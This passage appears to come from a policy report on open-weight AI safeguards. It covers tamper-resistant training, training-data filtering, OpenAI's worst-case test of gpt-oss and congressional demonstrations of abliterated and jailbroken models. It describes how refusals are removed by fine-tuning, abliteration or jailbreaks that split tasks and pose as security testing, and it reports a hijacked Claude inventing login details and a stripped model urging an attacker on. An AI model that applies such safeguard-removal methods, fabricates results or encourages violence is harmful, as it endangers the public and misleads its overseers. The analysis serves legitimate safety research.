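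Some defences did better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence against this attack, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such methods might therefore help a business avoid accidentally weakening its model's refusals, even if they do little against someone determined to remove those refusals.

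Fine-tuning is also only one way to tamper with a model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented in 2026, tested defences built to survive fine-tuning against attacks that involve no training and need fewer resources. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance because models can be tampered with in other ways.

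Other recent work changes how safeguards are tested or what they are meant to prevent. *TamperTest* tracks a model throughout a fine-tuning attack, because testing only before and after cannot show whether a safeguard failed immediately or near the end. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method meant to stop a released model from learning a particular ability from new data while keeping it useful for everything else. This goal is harder than preserving refusals and closer to what an open-weight developer needs.

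### Filtering the training data

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training usually start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead tested keeping that material out of the training text from the beginning. The researchers, mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on the same amount of text. The models differed in whether and how the researchers had filtered out biology that could be used in weapons.

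The filter first searched every document for terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. Even so, the group saw no loss in the model's abilities unrelated to biology.

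O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method, but did not restore the filtered knowledge. The researchers also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

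But filtering did not work as a safeguard when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about research papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts that contained the answers. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted the abstracts and fine-tuning combined.

How much this failure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can already find the right paper gains little from a model that only repeats it. A model might help a novice much more by finding papers they would miss, or by combining several. Casper and colleagues think that models, like human experts, may search better in fields they know. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with a search tool, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models. The failure also benefits medical researchers, who can restore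 the knowledge they need by giving the model the relevant papers.

The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models that had not been trained as chat assistants. O'Brien and colleagues chose and ran the attacks on their own defence, as TAR's developers had, and acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. It reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than trying to remove a subject entirely, so this result is little evidence against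 thorough filtering. But it does mean that a developer's claim to have filtered the data is not enough to show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### What it costs to restore filtered knowledge

Withstanding ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a scientific advance, but an attack of that length costs little. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at roughly $200, about what Lermen and colleagues spent to remove Llama 2's refusals in 2023.

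The training data may be harder to get. The biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used was part of a project that had cost more than $200,000, and its contents were fairly harmless by design. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and real expertise to assemble a collection of dangerous material. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the data must be. Attackers may also get some of this data from other models. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* cites 2026 research suggesting that even a safeguarded model's answers may help train harmful abilities into another model.

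The cost could be higher for larger models. The forum post models it with a simple formula:

cost = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

N is the number of weights in the new model, N₀ is 7 billion, C₀ is the cost of breaking the safeguard at that size, and *k* describes how quickly the cost grows with size. Suppose C₀ is $200 and *k* is 1, so that cost rises in proportion to size. A filtered model 100 times larger would then cost $20,000 to break. If only hardware improves, at the post's rate of 1.4-fold a year, the cost would fall to about $7,300 after three years. If training methods also improve, the post's combined rate is 4.2-fold a year, and the cost would fall to about $270 over the same period.

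These are illustrations, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of *k* for any safeguard. The faster rate also comes from the cost of training whole models and may not apply to fine-tuning. Still, the post makes a strong argument that no safeguard can cost an attacker more than training a comparable model from scratch, which is also getting cheaper. Tamper resistance can therefore only delay attackers. The value of that delay depends on what others do with it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

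### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in a small share of documents. Much of biology meets this condition, since a model that writes software or contracts needs very little virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from the few documents that contain them. That would explain why filtering doesn't prevent tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge.

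Hacking is closer to a general skill. Attackers look for flaws in a program in much the same way as engineers trying to fix them, and both rely on an ordinary understanding of code, networks and operating systems. A developer could leave manuals on attacking computers out of the training data, but a capable programming model might work out much of what they contain. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much programming material that the model would lose one of its most valuable uses.

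OpenAI's work on gpt-oss gives some support to this argument. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on hacking exercises and saw little improvement. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. A developer that fixes these faults to improve a model at office work or programming will probably also improve it at hacking, and filtering out hacking texts would not prevent this.

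TAR's good result for hacking is weak evidence that the method prevents misuse, because it comes from a multiple-choice test of what a model knows about hacking. A model that does badly on such a test might still be able to carry out a real attack with the right tools.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can't rely on any safeguard to survive modification, so they can instead assume that someone will remove them all and test how dangerous the resulting model would be. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, which it had delayed in July 2025 for more safety work.

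Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist datasets, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

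They compared the results with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss at its most dangerous was no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too. The second baseline was the best open-weight models already available, used to measure how much the release would add.

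In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. In hacking, it did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology, and went ahead with the release.

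Testing an altered version of a model is much more informative than testing only the unaltered one. On one biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. Testing altered versions can also give a developer a clear reason not to release a model, if one of them crosses a danger threshold.

OpenAI's study is weak evidence of safety. Its researchers had excellent tools, but they acknowledged that their datasets were small, that they had no examples of exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and that more elaborate software around the model might have raised its scores. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises if it could try each one 367 times. That many attempts would be impractical against a guarded network but possible for someone searching published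 code for flaws.

Later attackers can also use methods and data that did not exist when the developer ran its test, and newer AI models may help them with the engineering. The weights released in August 2025 have not changed, but an attacker in December 2026 can do more with them. The developer can repeat the test and learn that its estimate was too low, but by then it can't withdraw the model.

OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This understated what an attacker could already do with those models and may have overstated what gpt-oss added. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the comparison with existing models is a moving target and that OpenAI applied its own framework without outside oversight. Wallace and colleagues partly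 agree about the moving target, and warn developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Özcan and her co-authors add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. For six of them, developers reported some safety-related selection of training data, though two of these descriptions were no longer than three sentences. Only gpt-oss was released with a test of altered versions, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training for any of the ten. Developers may do more than they report, but Dombrowski and colleagues had also found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested what their models could do without safeguards. Thinking Machines has since run a test of this kind on its Inkling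 models.

### What researchers still don't know how to do

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, covering the whole life of an open-weight model:

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Finding out which harms filtering can prevent; filtering accurately across languages, media and model sizes; predicting when dangerous abilities will emerge from harmless data |
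| Training and unlearning | Making unlearning survive tampering; planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information that they look up |
| Testing altered models | Agreeing on rigorous tests; choosing which alterations to include in a worst case; finding the most revealing attacks without trying them all; testing thousands of models |
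| Releasing in stages | Keeping outsiders from reconstructing the withheld part of a model; making partly withheld models fast and cheap enough; finding out whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models after release | Making watermarks that survive alteration; identifying the model from which a copy descends; proving how a developer trained a model |

In the usual form of partial release, users run some of the model on their own computers and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer can then monitor use and stop the service if something goes wrong, which is useful as a trial before full release. However, communication between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Users also lose the independence that draws many of them to open weights, at least until the trial ends.

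Tracing could help investigators and researchers identify which original model an altered copy came from, though it does not prevent misuse. Current methods compare models in pairs, so covering a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. They also work poorly on copies that combine several models. Watermarks can disappear after routine changes such as fine-tuning or compression.

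Progress on these safeguards depends partly on who funds them. Casper and colleagues point out that private developers have little incentive to build strong safeguards for open-weight models, because the work is uncertain and even a good safeguard resists only limited tampering.

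## December 2025 to April 2026: demonstrations and briefings for Congress

Research on removable safeguards appeared mostly in technical papers, but members of Congress learned about the problem mainly from witnesses, company briefings and researchers' laptop demonstrations. How much they could check depended on which of these sources the information came from.

| Channel | Who speaks | Who can check it | What stays secret |
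|---|---|---|---|
| Public testimony | Witnesses invited by a committee, sometimes under oath | Anyone who reads the transcript | The logs and test results behind the testimony |
| Classified staff briefing | Experts from companies or agencies | Staff with security clearances | Nearly everything, apart from what participants tell reporters |
| Live demonstration | Researchers or campaigners, often while members type the questions | People in the room, who can see whether the model answers | Usually the full answers, and sometimes the models' names |
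| Private roundtable | Executives, experts and members | The other participants | Most of the discussion |
| Published test report | Government testers, academics or companies | Other researchers, if they can get the same model | The most dangerous questions and answers |

### Anthropic's testimony

In late November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about a spying campaign that the company had disclosed that month. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath before two of the committee's subcommittees on December 17. The transcript is public as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

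Graham told members that in mid-September Anthropic had caught a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company was highly confident that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, broke into a few of the networks, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the operators. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, as much as a team of ten people under one manager.

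The written testimony acknowledged the attack's limits. Most of the break-ins failed. Claude often invented results, including login details, so the operators had to check its output. They also had to approve the important steps. The techniques were all familiar to security professionals.

The campaign used a jailbroken closed model, so Anthropic could act against it. The company noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, warned the targets, and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical traces with other AI companies.

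Graham drew on this response to argue for controls on advanced chips. He said the group had used an American model because American models were the best, which had allowed Anthropic to see what it was doing. If Chinese developers could buy enough advanced chips, they might build equally capable models without Anthropic's safeguards, and then "we simply won't see the attacks coming". He asked Congress to make CAISI's testing permanent in law, improve channels for sharing threat intelligence, and keep advanced chips out of China. He did not ask it to restrict open weights, although his argument about chips applies just as well to them. In a written answer after the hearing, he called control over chips the most important structural safeguard available.

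Another witness, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates, warned that American companies that build DeepSeek's open-weight models into their software are trusting China with some of their decisions. He cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects unwelcome to the Chinese government. In April 2026 the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, opened a joint investigation of Chinese models with the chairman of the House's China committee (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

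At a public hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had needed two weeks to notice the campaign. He also suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. That would catch some attackers, but also many people whose job is to find and fix such flaws.

The public transcript also lets readers check later accounts for exaggeration. Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, but Magaziner described the campaign as an attack on the United States. Graham had also testified that people still did 10% to 20% of the work, but four months later Politico's *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) called the campaign the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack.

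Outsiders could not check the estimate because Anthropic holds the logs, but they could judge the reasons Anthropic gave for blaming China. The targets matched known Chinese interests, the group used a sophisticated network to hide its location, and the operators took lunch breaks and holidays on a Chinese schedule. Witnesses must also file a disclosure form, and Graham (2025) used his to address federal grants and contracts related to the hearing. That is narrower than the question of whether a witness's employer would profit from the policies the witness recommends.

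### CivAI's private demonstrations

CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, lets officials watch or try demonstrations of what AI can do. In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described an app that CivAI had taken to about two dozen private meetings with the offices of lawmakers, national security officials and congressional committees. The app got Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. A user could click a button to have any step explained further.

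TIME wrote that the app had stripped away the models' safeguards. But both models were closed, so the app must have jailbroken them. Both were old by then, and TIME noted that the companies had made their newer models harder to jailbreak.

The reporter could not tell whether the instructions would work. CivAI's co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara said independent biologists and virologists had judged them "by and large correct", but TIME did not name these experts. Google replied that it could not verify research it had not been able to review. Anthropic had run trials to see how much its models could help a novice create dangerous pathogens, and by its measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the danger threshold.

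CivAI and Anthropic could both be right, because a novice may be unable to carry out even accurate instructions. Hiregowdara disputed this, saying that the models also supply the practical tips people normally pick up in a laboratory. Unlike a demonstration in a congressional office, a trial with novices could settle the question.

The demonstration was better evidence that guardrails can fail. Hiregowdara recalled showing it to senior staff at a congressional office that worked on national security. They were shocked, because a major AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. A single counterexample refutes a claim that broad, but if the lobbyists meant only their company's newest model, a demonstration with older ones did not contradict them.

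Groups had already used demonstrations like these to reach officials. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had filled a room in a House office building with them in February 2025, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). CivAI had also presented to a working group of lawmakers from several states and testified before a Texas House committee, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

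### The session of April 22

On April 22, 2026, House members questioned AI models whose safeguards had been removed. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology and Education Center (NCITE) ran the closed-door session with the House Homeland Security Committee. NCITE is a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. NCITE (2026) identifies the presenters as its own researchers and students, led by Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, although Politico called them department researchers and officials. NCITE states on its website that its views are not necessarily the department's official policy.

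The organisers used models from the United States and abroad, and concealed the models' names. They explained the difference between "censored" models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and "abliterated" ones. NCITE also gave reporters an example from its research, in which users asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on the celebration of the country's 250th anniversary in Washington that would harm as many people as possible. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

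Members then typed their own questions. Garbarino, a New York Republican, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and in under three seconds got an answer that included where to look for a member. Others asked about bombings and school shootings. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said afterward that models without safeguards had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb.

The members who spoke to reporters were alarmed. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get most of these tools. He said Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios. August Pfluger of Texas said AI needed guardrails and Congress should work with industry to keep children safe. But better guardrails on commercial chatbots would not affect the altered models he had just used.

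Ogles also said the software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* corrected him in May, reporting that people download such models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub. Both sites belong to known companies that lawmakers can question and regulate.

Politico reported that the session was open to all House members, while NCITE later said it was for the committee's 33 members. The committee was impressed enough to ask NCITE back on September 1 to give demonstrations for all of Congress. NCITE (2026) described seven laptop stations on subjects such as propaganda, choosing targets and predicting the outcome of an attack. At one station, a congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from the model, asked whether to go through with it, and got the reply "Yes, you should." Don Bacon, a Nebraska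 Republican whose district includes the university, had not heard of abliterated models before.

### The classified briefings of April 23

The day after NCITE's April session, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed the same committee's staff. The companies' briefings, which are easy to confuse with NCITE's, were classified and concerned new closed models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI was giving access to GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. The briefings also covered a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models through distillation.

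Almost everything the public knows about these meetings comes from a committee aide and the companies. The aide told Axios that the meetings covered what the new models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do. As with Anthropic's private biology briefings in 2023, outsiders cannot tell what evidence the staff saw or whether anyone challenged it.

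The distillation claims are better documented publicly. On February 12, OpenAI released a memo to the House's China committee that accused DeepSeek of continuing to train its models on ChatGPT's answers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI also argued in the memo that when a company copies abilities this way, the safeguards are often lost, making misuse in biology and chemistry more likely, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The White House memo argued that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protocols, according to the security association ASIS International.

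Some of this must be true, because distillation can't copy the classifiers and account checks that a developer runs around a closed model. Whether the model's refusals carry over depends on which answers the copier collects and what other training it does. This matters for open weights because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, as do two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. In February, Anthropic accused all three of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reported.

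These claims soon became part of the record in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the China committee, responded to OpenAI's memo by saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited the memo in written testimony to the same committee. Although the memo is public, only the companies making the claims have the full records of who used their models and what they asked.

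Other contacts were less formal. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark met privately with committee members from both parties in March. Garbarino was also holding private roundtables with technology executives. A House subcommittee held its own roundtable on April 16. According to an account reprinted in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), members raised subjects including federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, pornographic fakes, and military AI that might refuse to attack on moral grounds. Roundtables can show what worries legislators, but participants don't have to support their claims with evidence.

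On May 13, Anthropic gave members a live demonstration of Mythos behind closed doors. Ogles and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed it, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Because the briefing had no public transcript, members who missed it had to rely on what staff or colleagues told them.

### What a demonstration can prove

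CivAI describes its demonstrations as "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security official in charge of science and technology, made a similar case for NCITE's September event, saying that typing in an attack and seeing the response was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". Firsthand use can be persuasive, and it shows members that the model answers, but they usually can't tell whether the answer is correct, whether it goes beyond what a search engine would find, or whether anyone could use it.

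One way to measure what a demonstration adds is to compare two probabilities:

strength of evidence = P(the model answers, if it gives real uplift) ÷ P(the model answers, if it gives none)

A ratio near 1 means the demonstration should hardly change anyone's mind about uplift. A stripped model answers almost every request, whether or not it can give useful help. In tests reported by the CTC at West Point, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, and so is their ratio.

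Suppose instead that experts grade the answer against what a search engine finds. To use invented figures, a model that gives real uplift might pass this test 80% of the time, and one that gives none might pass 20% of the time. A pass is then four times as likely if the model gives real uplift, so someone who put the odds of real uplift at 1 to 3 should raise them to 4 to 3 after a pass.

The same demonstration is strong evidence that people can remove safeguards and that others can easily get the resulting models, which many members had not known. NCITE paired one refusal with one answer, which makes the contrast look sharper than it usually is. Across all 27 models in the CTC study, most with their safeguards intact, only 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered.

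Some of the questions at the April session were poor tests of uplift. The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply. The speed of the answer about kidnapping was also irrelevant, since chatbots answer most questions in seconds. It would have been more useful to know whether the answer contained anything missing from a representative's public schedule.

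The models also gave encouragement, whereas an ordinary search engine does not praise a user's plan. Hunter told NPR that the encouragement worried him more than the information, especially for people with few other social connections. A congressional staffer's test can show that a model encourages violence, but not how often such encouragement leads someone to act.

### Comparisons that would make a demonstration informative

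The simplest improvement is to compare the model's answers with what a search engine can find. For each harmful request, the CTC study used software to run equivalent web searches and compile what a competent person could have found in a similar time. It then graded how much the model's answer added, and checked accuracy for requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

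A legislator can learn much more from these results than from a live answer, because a model could have failed the test and 12 of them never exceeded the public baseline. The results still measure the quality of a text, and a person might be unable to follow even accurate instructions. NCITE could easily have let members make a similar, rough comparison themselves by placing a laptop with an ordinary search engine beside each of its seven stations.

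Experts can also check the answers, preferably without knowing which came from a model. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, gave outsiders some access to this kind of evidence. It documents conversations with three models from 2024, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1, and concludes that they gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus. This supports CivAI's claim about accuracy, and other biologists can publicly dispute the judgment. The paper does not show how many novices would succeed with the guidance.

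Answering that requires a trial with people, some of whom have only the internet. A presentation to the California Assembly explained why the comparison matters. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, prepared slides on the subject in May 2025, which the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee has published. Esvelt (2025), in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, summarised three early studies of whether AI helped people plan biological attacks:

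| Study | Participants | Was there an internet-only group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, November 2023 | 20 students and PhDs in technical fields | No | A stripped Llama 2 was much more helpful than the ordinary version |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | Yes | No significant gain from GPT-4, but no significant evidence that it made no difference |
| RAND, January 2024 | Teams of three, with up to 80 hours over seven weeks | Yes | No significant difference |

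Like NCITE's demonstration, the MIT study compares a stripped model with one that refuses. The two studies with an internet-only group did not support the conclusion that stripping a model made it dangerous, although anyone who saw only the comparison with a refusing model would conclude that it did.

Esvelt told lawmakers that models had improved since early 2024, and that the best ones already outperformed experts in their own specialties in one test of troubleshooting virology experiments. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued. He also pointed out that developers had repeatedly patched closed models but could not do the same for open-weight ones, which were less capable "for the moment". He thought releasing the weights of future models that could give world-leading scientific advice would create major security vulnerabilities with no solution in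 sight.

Lawmakers had to take some of Esvelt's evidence on trust. He withheld the name of one pathogen that models had identified as a particular concern, and he gave few details of a toxin that a model had helped him design. He expected the toxin to be more potent than any natural one, which is much weaker evidence than a laboratory result. He began with slides on his history and possible bias, which helped lawmakers weigh his judgment.

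In his strongest demonstration, which did not depend on a chatbot, his team had used a false identity to order pieces of DNA that could together produce the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. This tested a real barrier, because the suppliers could have refused the orders. It also showed legislators a specific weakness to fix, which a frightening chatbot answer rarely does.

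Without such comparisons, people can easily read too much into a demonstration. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents drawn from the news. Its entry *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* lists the April session as an incident with "realized harm" and gives the type of harm as death, although nobody was hurt at the session. AI software generated the entry, and the OECD does not treat such entries as its official view, but anyone who counts incidents in the database may include this one.

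### Motives and evidence

Closed developers have evidence that nobody else can supply. Only Anthropic could have reported how the Chinese group used Claude, and only the developer of an unreleased model can show Congress what that model can do. These companies also run trials to measure how much their models help novices, which requires expert staff and money. A legislator who ignored them because of their commercial interests would lose some of the best available evidence about AI misuse.

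They would also gain from many of the policies that such evidence supports. Open-weight models compete with theirs, often at a much lower price, and Chinese companies make several of the strongest. Keeping advanced chips out of China would slow those competitors, as would a crackdown on distillation, which would also protect the companies' own technology from copying. Amodei had the same conflict of interest when he warned senators about open models in 2023. Live demonstrations can also serve the business of a company like Anthropic, which sells some of the most advanced American models. After the Mythos briefing in May, a committee aide told CyberScoop that it had reinforced the urgency of getting such models to federal cyber defenders.

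Self-interest does not explain everything the companies said. Graham told Congress that spies had misused Anthropic's own product and that the company had taken two weeks to notice. These admissions could have driven customers away, which makes them more believable than a complaint about a rival. OpenAI has interests on both sides because it has also released open weights. Commercial interest can also lead a company to understate a danger, as CivAI's story about the lobbyists suggests.

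The other speakers have interests too. CivAI wants the public to hold developers responsible for the harm they cause, so it has reason to choose alarming examples. NCITE sells no model, but it depends on government funding and may benefit when officials find its subject urgent. Developers of open models, and the sites that host them, gain from light regulation. The creator of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that a very small group of companies was deciding what was acceptable for AI to tell people. He argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. He has an interest in defending his tool, but many supporters of open weights share his concern about concentrated power.

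Legislators can handle these conflicts partly by asking who else could repeat the test. For a closed model, perhaps nobody outside the company could, except CAISI, AISI or a few chosen evaluators. The CTC study objects that developers mostly measure safety in private, against their own standards, with no duty to publish the results. For an open-weight model, any well-equipped laboratory can download the same weights and try to reproduce the finding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result when it later reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from its competitor Z.ai, but others could test the same model.

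## Spring to autumn 2026: who uses safety-stripped models and what harm is documented

Altered models like those NCITE showed members of Congress in April 2026 have become common. In late May, NPR reported that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR also cited NCITE research finding that abliterated models on the site outnumber those stripped by other methods. Different people often alter the same original and post it in several sizes, so the 6,000 listings probably come from far fewer original models.

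Software has made removing a model's safeguards much easier by automating the work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

The Financial Times tested this with Alice in May. Its report, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, describes stripping the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 with a publicly available tool, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

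The test is good evidence that stripping a model has become quick and easy, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous stripped models are. Both models were more than a year old, reference works list the lethal doses of well-known poisons, and the newspaper did not report comparing the answers with what a search engine would find. Alice tests models for AI developers, so it may gain business from alarming results.

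Google told the newspaper that abliteration is a known problem for all open models, and that it evaluates its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company releases a model it considers a "catastrophic" risk only if it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Pre-launch evaluations are most useful when they include versions of the model that no longer refuse, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. GitHub, which hosts the tool, said it bans content that directly supports attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it thinks such code has educational value and benefits security researchers overall.

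### Downloads, users and harm

The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. These figures are his own and average about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the total. At the rate Casper and colleagues found, the unaltered gpt-oss-120b alone would reach 13 million downloads on one site in a little over four months.

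Download counts don't measure how many people use a model or what they ask it to do. They can overstate the number of users, because one person may download several versions to find one that runs well, and a company's servers may fetch the same model every time they start. They can also understate it, because one person can copy a model onto other people's machines or use it to build a website that thousands of people use.

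Many people want such models for lawful purposes. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and NCITE's Sam Hunter said that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. Some people are tired of chatbots that refuse innocent requests, such as a crime novelist's request for a realistic poisoning scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. NPR found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, which is legal in many countries if it involves only consenting adults.

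Nobody knows how common each of these uses is, because developers have no logs from models that people run themselves. Evidence of misuse therefore comes from what users say about themselves, what investigators find on suspects' devices, and files that attackers leave exposed.

This skews the public record toward closed models. Suppose criminals misuse closed models and safety-stripped models 100 times each. If developers detect 20 of the closed-model cases and investigators discover 2 of the others, closed models will appear to be misused ten times as often, even though misuse was equally common. A short list of cases involving stripped models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare, and it doesn't support claims that the misuse is widespread.

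### Terrorism and violent extremism

NPR's example of an extremist using an altered model comes from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors extremist groups. The project found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a well-known American building. "Uncensored" could describe a safety-stripped model, but the person may have been boasting, and NPR did not connect the claim to any attack.

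NPR noted that people have also used ordinary chatbots to plan mass violence. In January 2025, for example, Las Vegas police said that a man who had blown up a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public online, along with warnings. He had not needed a stripped model to get it, and for this kind of question, removing refusals may add little to what a determined person can already find.

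The other evidence comes from tests, such as NCITE's tests of abliterated models and the Government Accountability Office's tests of jailbroken closed platforms. Some answers in the CTC study at West Point went beyond public information, but even there nobody tried to carry out a plan.

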